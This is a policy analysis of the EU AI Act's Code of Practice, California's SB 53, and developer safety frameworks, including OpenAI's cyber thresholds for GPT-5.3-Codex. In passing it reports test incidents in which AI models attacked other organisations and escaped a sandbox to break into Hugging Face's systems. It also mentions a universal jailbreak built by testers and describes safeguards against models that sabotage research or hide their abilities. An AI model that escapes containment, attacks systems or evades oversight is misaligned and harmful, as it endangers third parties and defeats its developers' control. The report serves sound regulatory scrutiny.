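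In addition to running its own tests, the company must have the model tested by qualified evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. This condition does not clearly rule out paying evaluators a fee, but an organisation that relied on the company for most of its income would probably fail it. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

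A company must use external evaluators unless it has shown the model to be similarly safe to an earlier one, or it searched early and found nobody adequately qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company that wants to rely on a failed search for evaluators has to plan ahead. The Code cites a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. If the company in the example holds such a call and then allows another 20 business days for testing, it must open the call by 9 August to be ready on 4 October. That schedule leaves no time to negotiate contracts or act on the results.

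The exception for developers that search for a qualified outside evaluator and fail to find one could become important. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Developers have some reason to stress the shortage because they benefit from the exception, but the Code does limit who qualifies by requiring evaluators to have expertise in the specific risk, experience in testing models and their own information security.

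After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, to help it monitor the model in use. It must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service or endangering the public. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

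### Lighter treatment for similarly safe models

Suppose that in 2028 the same company trains a cheaper model that also exceeds 10^25 FLOP but is no more capable than the first. The Code allows the company to treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer", using the first as a reference model, to avoid repeating work.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and have a Model Report on file with the AI Office. The company must also know the model well, which in practice usually means having built it. Another developer's model qualifies only if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.

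The company compares the new model with the old one separately for each risk. The new model must not be able to cause the harm in any materially different way that the company can foresee. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, that would materially raise the risk. A new model that scored the same but could run programs on its own for much longer might fail this last condition.

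If the model qualifies on a risk, the company needs no external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies on every risk, the company also avoids the six-monthly updates. The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain in a Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

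Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through its assessment. This concession is generous, since those models may never have been tested to the Code's standard. But it will matter less each year, because a new model must score no higher than its reference model, and few developers would train a large model in 2027 only to match one from 2025.

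### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report is the company's case for releasing the model, with the evidence behind it. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and how it made the decision. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. If the case depends on the model refusing to help with cyberattacks, an easy new method of removing refusals would be one such condition.

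The report must give all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how staff elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help the office notice, for instance, that a model failed a test because a tool was broken.

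The company also describes:

- the model's design, training and expected uses
- its safety and security measures and the limits of its safety measures
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months
- reports by external evaluators, or the reason why there were none
- technical developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient way of training.

A company's Model Report must include a model specification, which sets out how the company intends the model to behave, what it should refuse and how it should rank conflicting instructions. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that some developers already publish such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The report must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before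 a user types anything.

The company must give the AI Office access to its model report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must then supply an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risk landscape. It must still complete the full risk assessment before release, so the extra time is only for writing the report.

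The company must revise its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release, such as a serious incident, a new way of using the model or a better test. It must complete the revision within a reasonable time and send the new version within five business days after that. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the case, such as by adding powerful new tools, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers receive the change.

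The six-monthly update applies to a company's most capable models even without such an event. The company can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports.

### Signing the Code, signing part of it, or using other means

A company that signs the whole Code commits to the process above and to the chapters on transparency and copyright. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. Google signed in the summer of 2025 but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

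xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, and must find other ways to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis, since the safety chapter includes provisions on external evaluators, six-monthly reports and free access for outside researchers, which Article 55 does not mention. Supporters of the Code can reply that Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and that somebody has to work out what this means in practice.

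A provider that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties. According to an annotated copy of *Article 55*, it must then either follow a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU recognises for this purpose) or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Following a standard would give the provider a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

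Signing the Code brings benefits, but Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how those companies work. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

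The guidelines suggest that companies that have not signed the Code compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so the Code also influences companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

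This makes the third strategy most useful to a company with a specific objection and a good alternative, such as a more secure way to test a model than the Code foresees. A company that wants to do less gains little, because it still has to convince the AI Office that its measures are adequate. A signatory, by contrast, accepts fixed dates and specific tasks, which make its failures easy to identify. Missing a date in the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it would be hard to justify.

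Some signatories prepared publicly for enforcement. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

### The Commission's powers over models

Article 55 had been in force for a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed their practices with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission says it still prefers to begin with such a dialogue.

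The European Commission can formally request documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and the provider must give it access. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can also order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases, according to Mondaq, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

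The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose a fine without proving that a model was unsafe. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough, and that the Commission's powers extend to companies headquartered outside the EU.

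A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it covers the technical means of accessing a model, how independent experts are chosen for evaluations, and a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

These powers over models are separate from the AI Office's powers over AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

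The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, mainly concerns AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone Article 55. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

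Article 75a allows the AI Office to inspect a company's premises and interview people, but Mondaq describes this as a power over AI systems. An investigation of a developer's model under Article 55 may not by itself allow officials to enter the developer's offices.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. The draft appears to concern AI systems rather than models, since the corresponding regulation for models was already in force.

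### The first requests and what followed

The Commission sent its first information requests within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received a request.

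The requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring, as well as copyright and the summaries of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Because the requests covered external evaluations, the AI Office may already be checking how companies use the exceptions in the Code.

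It is less clear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Borak says the requests to more than 30 companies covered safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, however, the group of more than 30 received the copyright questions because they had neither published their summaries nor taken part in informal dialogues. The number that had to account for their evaluations may therefore have been much smaller.

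The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply was optional. When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and it risks a fine only if it answers and the answer is misleading. Mondaq, however, describes requests about models as binding, with fines for companies that ignore them or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

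The Commission did not send requests to every provider. Its vice-president, Virkkunen, explained that it had already been in close contact with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, she told the news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

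The Commission sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had signed the Code. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests, and such incidents also raise separate reporting duties. Receiving questions does not in itself mean that the Commission has found a breach. By 11 October, it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, Arab48 reported.

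The AI Office has a small staff to review this much material. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff members were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They have outside help from the scientific panel and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But 40 people cannot repeat every developer's evaluations, so they will probably have to examine a few models closely and rely on Model Reports for the rest.

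The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, and the AI Office could use a well-documented complaint as grounds for a formal request.

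*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a fine, a formal finding of infringement or an order to restrict a model.

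## California's SB 53 and the framework a developer must follow

California gives developers more discretion over testing and release decisions than the EU Code does. The Code lets signatories choose their own levels of acceptable risk but prescribes in detail how they must test a model and justify releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Newsom set up a working group after vetoing SB 1047 and asked it for a new approach to regulating frontier models.

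### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer above the 10^26 threshold and heavier ones on large frontier developers. The threshold applies only to foundation models, which are trained on a broad range of data and can do many different tasks, so the law doesn't cover a model that only forecasts the weather, however much compute its training used.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold and brings the developer under the law. The statute does not mention synthetic data.

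A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. For example, a company that uses 5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model originally trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would become a provider under the EU's one-third test, but on this reading California's law would not cover it.

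Because the $500 million revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, a small laboratory that belongs to a big company is classed as a large developer. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

California has no equivalent of the EU's notification and rebuttal procedures. Developers work out for themselves whether SB 53 covers them, and they cannot gain an exemption by showing that a model is harmless. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

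### What each tier owes

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it at least once a year |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts by the day of deployment | Summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments |
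| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the same office | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about following the framework |
| Employees | Allow protected disclosures, without retaliation, and give notice of these rights | Run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the law | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

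A smaller developer's transparency report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers also include the summaries in the table.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the developer's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report. To cover internal use, the law separately requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

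SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack or serious crime counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a power grid may fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model through each step. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

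The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes an employee and the case reaches court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

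Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and only against a large developer. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of either size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU could fine a company with €500 million in turnover up to €15 million. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so the difference could be smaller if one failure counted as many violations.

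### Rules that developers write for themselves

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the resulting assessments
- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use
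- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased weights against theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model's evasion of oversight.

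The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and pass marks for these, as the state sets none. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer then fails to comply with them.

This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a specific promise is more useful but carries more legal risk. Suppose two large developers each have a model that breaks into 22 of the 40 practice networks in the earlier example. The first has promised in its framework to filter out hacking requests before it releases any model that succeeds on 20 or more. The second has promised only to consider relevant test results and apply suitable safeguards. Both release their models without a filter. The Attorney General can show that the first developer broke its own rule by comparing two numbers. To show that the second broke its promise, he would have to prove that releasing the model without a filter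 was unsuitable, and the developer's experts would dispute that.

Outside experts are one of the ten subjects a developer's framework must address. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain" their input, so it might not violate the framework if it consulted nobody. OpenAI commits more firmly to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although it also decides what is acceptable.

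Several parts of the law discourage vague frameworks. For example, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", so the Attorney General could argue that a framework that doesn't properly explain its thresholds does not comply. No court appears to have decided how much detail is enough.

Publication also lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it did. In February 2026, a watchdog group compared OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with the company's published commitments and accused it of breaking SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

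The ban on misleading statements applies even when a framework promises little. A company that falsely claims to have tested a model without its safeguards breaks the law even if its framework didn't require that test. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reported a low score because of an undetected fault in its test would probably not violate the ban, unless its staff had ignored obvious signs of the fault.

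METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares California's rule with the EU Code. The Code requires "measurable" risk tiers, while California requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds. A company that has signed the Code and uses one document for both has to meet the Code's stricter wording.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The October 2024 version kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams.

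If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

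Anthropic explained that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also added commitments, including a public risk report every three to six months. At least one outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers models of this kind and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

SB 53 did not restrict Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic does not use that policy to comply with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and kept the older policy as a voluntary document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to publish such a plan.

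If the old pledge had been in the compliance framework, dropping it would almost certainly have been a material modification. Anthropic would then have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have needed the state's permission. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require the new framework to be as strict as the old one. The 30-day limit also seems to let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the change afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, since the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

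SB 53 does not require a developer to promise to pause, because none of the ten subjects its framework must cover concerns when it would stop work. Many companies had included such conditions voluntarily. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. METR used the version of Anthropic's policy from before the rewrite.

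The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers anything a frontier developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic was free to withdraw its pledge, but it could not lawfully have kept the pledge on its website while secretly ignoring it. In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments. That description is fair, though developers can still abandon those commitments openly.

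### Two published frameworks compared

OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) did not state which document had served as its framework since January. Like Anthropic, the company keeps a separate voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Both companies have separated what they promise under the law from what they consider best practice. This lets them experiment in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time they depart from it, but the state may be unable to enforce their most ambitious commitments.

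Anthropic and OpenAI define the risks differently. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so its framework includes harmful manipulation, which California does not require. It also covers models that help people carry out large cyberattacks, without requiring, as California does, that human oversight be absent. Its wording is narrower than the statute's in one respect, as it refers to more than 50 fatalities but omits serious injuries. This may have little effect, since OpenAI states elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

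Both companies use tiers of capability. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. A model in the second cyber tier gives substantial help to small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable and refers to test scores it fixed in advance, but the framework does not include the scores, so an outsider cannot tell from a published result whether a model has reached a tier.

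OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement, and gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. Its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds that METR quotes from the Preparedness Framework. These thresholds, once voluntary, are now part of the document that OpenAI must follow by law. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers.

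The law allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions, but this is weak evidence of openness, because a developer doesn't have to justify leaving out a test score that was never in its framework.

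Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than SB 53 by requiring outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The law doesn't assign that task to anyone outside the company, but it does require the company to keep the full text, which would help the Attorney General in a later investigation.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. SB 53 requires none of these. The law also gives the state no power to stop a release and no routine access to models or test data, so officials depend heavily on what the developer and its employees tell them. When SB 53 took effect, California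 did not require an audit of compliance with it, and lawmakers considered the use of outside auditors separately.

Anthropic praised SB 53 for formalising practices that responsible developers already followed, which gives critics another argument against it. If Anthropic is right, the law mostly affects developers that would otherwise have disclosed less, and makes little difference to other developers' safeguards.

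Supporters argue that little is known about which standards are right. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it admitted that it could not yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It had already dropped some fixed testing rules in 2024 because they could become outdated. If a developer with full access to its own models cannot settle these questions, a legislature would probably do worse. A bad test is also harder to replace in a statute than in a company's framework.

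Disclosure also gives lawmakers information they could use to write stricter rules. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. The Legislature found that voluntary reporting had not been consistent enough to protect the public. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, citing the working group's advice and the lessons of SB 1047, although it would have preferred a federal law.

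The argument for starting with disclosure is a stronger reason to keep required test scores out of the law than to leave out outside checks. An auditor could examine whether a developer had followed its framework without the state deciding what the framework should contain. Starting with disclosure also depends on someone taking the next step once the reports show what is going wrong.

### The Attorney General's actions in 2026

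California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July 2026. At the end of September, he demanded information from OpenAI about this and other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

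On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its test environments better.

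SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so the Attorney General can bring a public nuisance claim regardless of what a developer has written in its framework. For the testing allegation, this lets him argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate even if it took every one it had promised. To win a penalty for breach of the framework, he would have to identify a commitment that OpenAI failed to keep. One candidate is its statement that it runs models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and restricts their outgoing connections by default. OpenAI could answer that it did have a sandbox and that the models got out. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a court imposing a penalty under SB 53.

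## OpenAI's cyber levels and duties that follow from test results

When a duty depends on test results, California lets the developer decide what the results mean. The EU Code does too, at least until the AI Office questions the developer's decision. OpenAI had to make this decision several times in 2026 as its models became better at breaking into computer systems, and it published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to follow how this kind of rule works.

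### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI first published its voluntary Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The framework concerns disasters that cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which are larger than those California's law concerns.

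| | High cyber capability | Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
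| During development | Security controls, for example on access to the weights | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model, which might cause harm by itself | Same halt |
| Release | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Covered models go through automated tests before release. For each test, staff set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's leaders then judge whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of those leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence and can ask for a closer study, such as attacks by human experts. It sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board can reverse that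 decision.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, believe that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses the same two cyber definitions for its second and third tiers but sets no specific safeguard for either. The instruction to halt development at Critical is in the voluntary policy. The fuller framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more specific, since the Code calls for safeguards for each tier.

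### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary High

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI judged that model below High but expected a later one to cross the threshold soon. In December, OpenAI announced that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High.

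GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cyber. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company explains that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests:

- On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, it did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
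- On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor.
- On a set of 15 simulated networks, it completed 12, against 8 for its predecessor. One success in 16 attempts was enough to count.

GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached the High level because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench. The company ran 34 of the benchmark's tasks, so the two models' results differed by about one task. That small difference may have contributed to whether a set of safeguards applied.

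OpenAI considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and respond to an attack.

Outside test results were mixed and would hardly have justified classifying GPT-5.3-Codex as High on their own. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks and 72% of its tasks on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100% and 80%, though the scores are only loosely comparable because the test software differed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tasks in Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks.

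Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. His wording was less careful than the system card's, because it sounds like a finding rather than a precaution.

The classification required safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and planned to restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Customers who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute still took only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works for many different requests. On deliberately difficult examples, the automated monitor caught 89% of the answers it should have, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were not in the prohibited or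 high-risk categories. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable because several safeguards worked together.

OpenAI's own policy required these safeguards. No statute specified what OpenAI had to do when a model reached High, but SB 53 could make commitments in the company's framework enforceable. A watchdog soon argued that OpenAI had broken one of them.

### The Midas Project's claim under SB 53

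The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The disputed safeguards are meant to protect against the model's own actions, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

The Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The requirement has no further condition, but the adjacent description of the risk refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

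The Midas Project held that High cyber capability triggered the requirement. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the system card, it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the condition explicit in future versions.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because the condition appears in the explanation of a risk and not in the list of required safeguards. Another part of the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it suggests responding with a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. He objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before release.

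The wording mattered because OpenAI's existing safeguards would probably have been inadequate. The company monitored its staff's use of the model but reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not have been sufficient for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was weak. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. It also wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI had assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it left out the extra safeguards because it had no clear evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the stricter standard to autonomy too, it might have had to add them.

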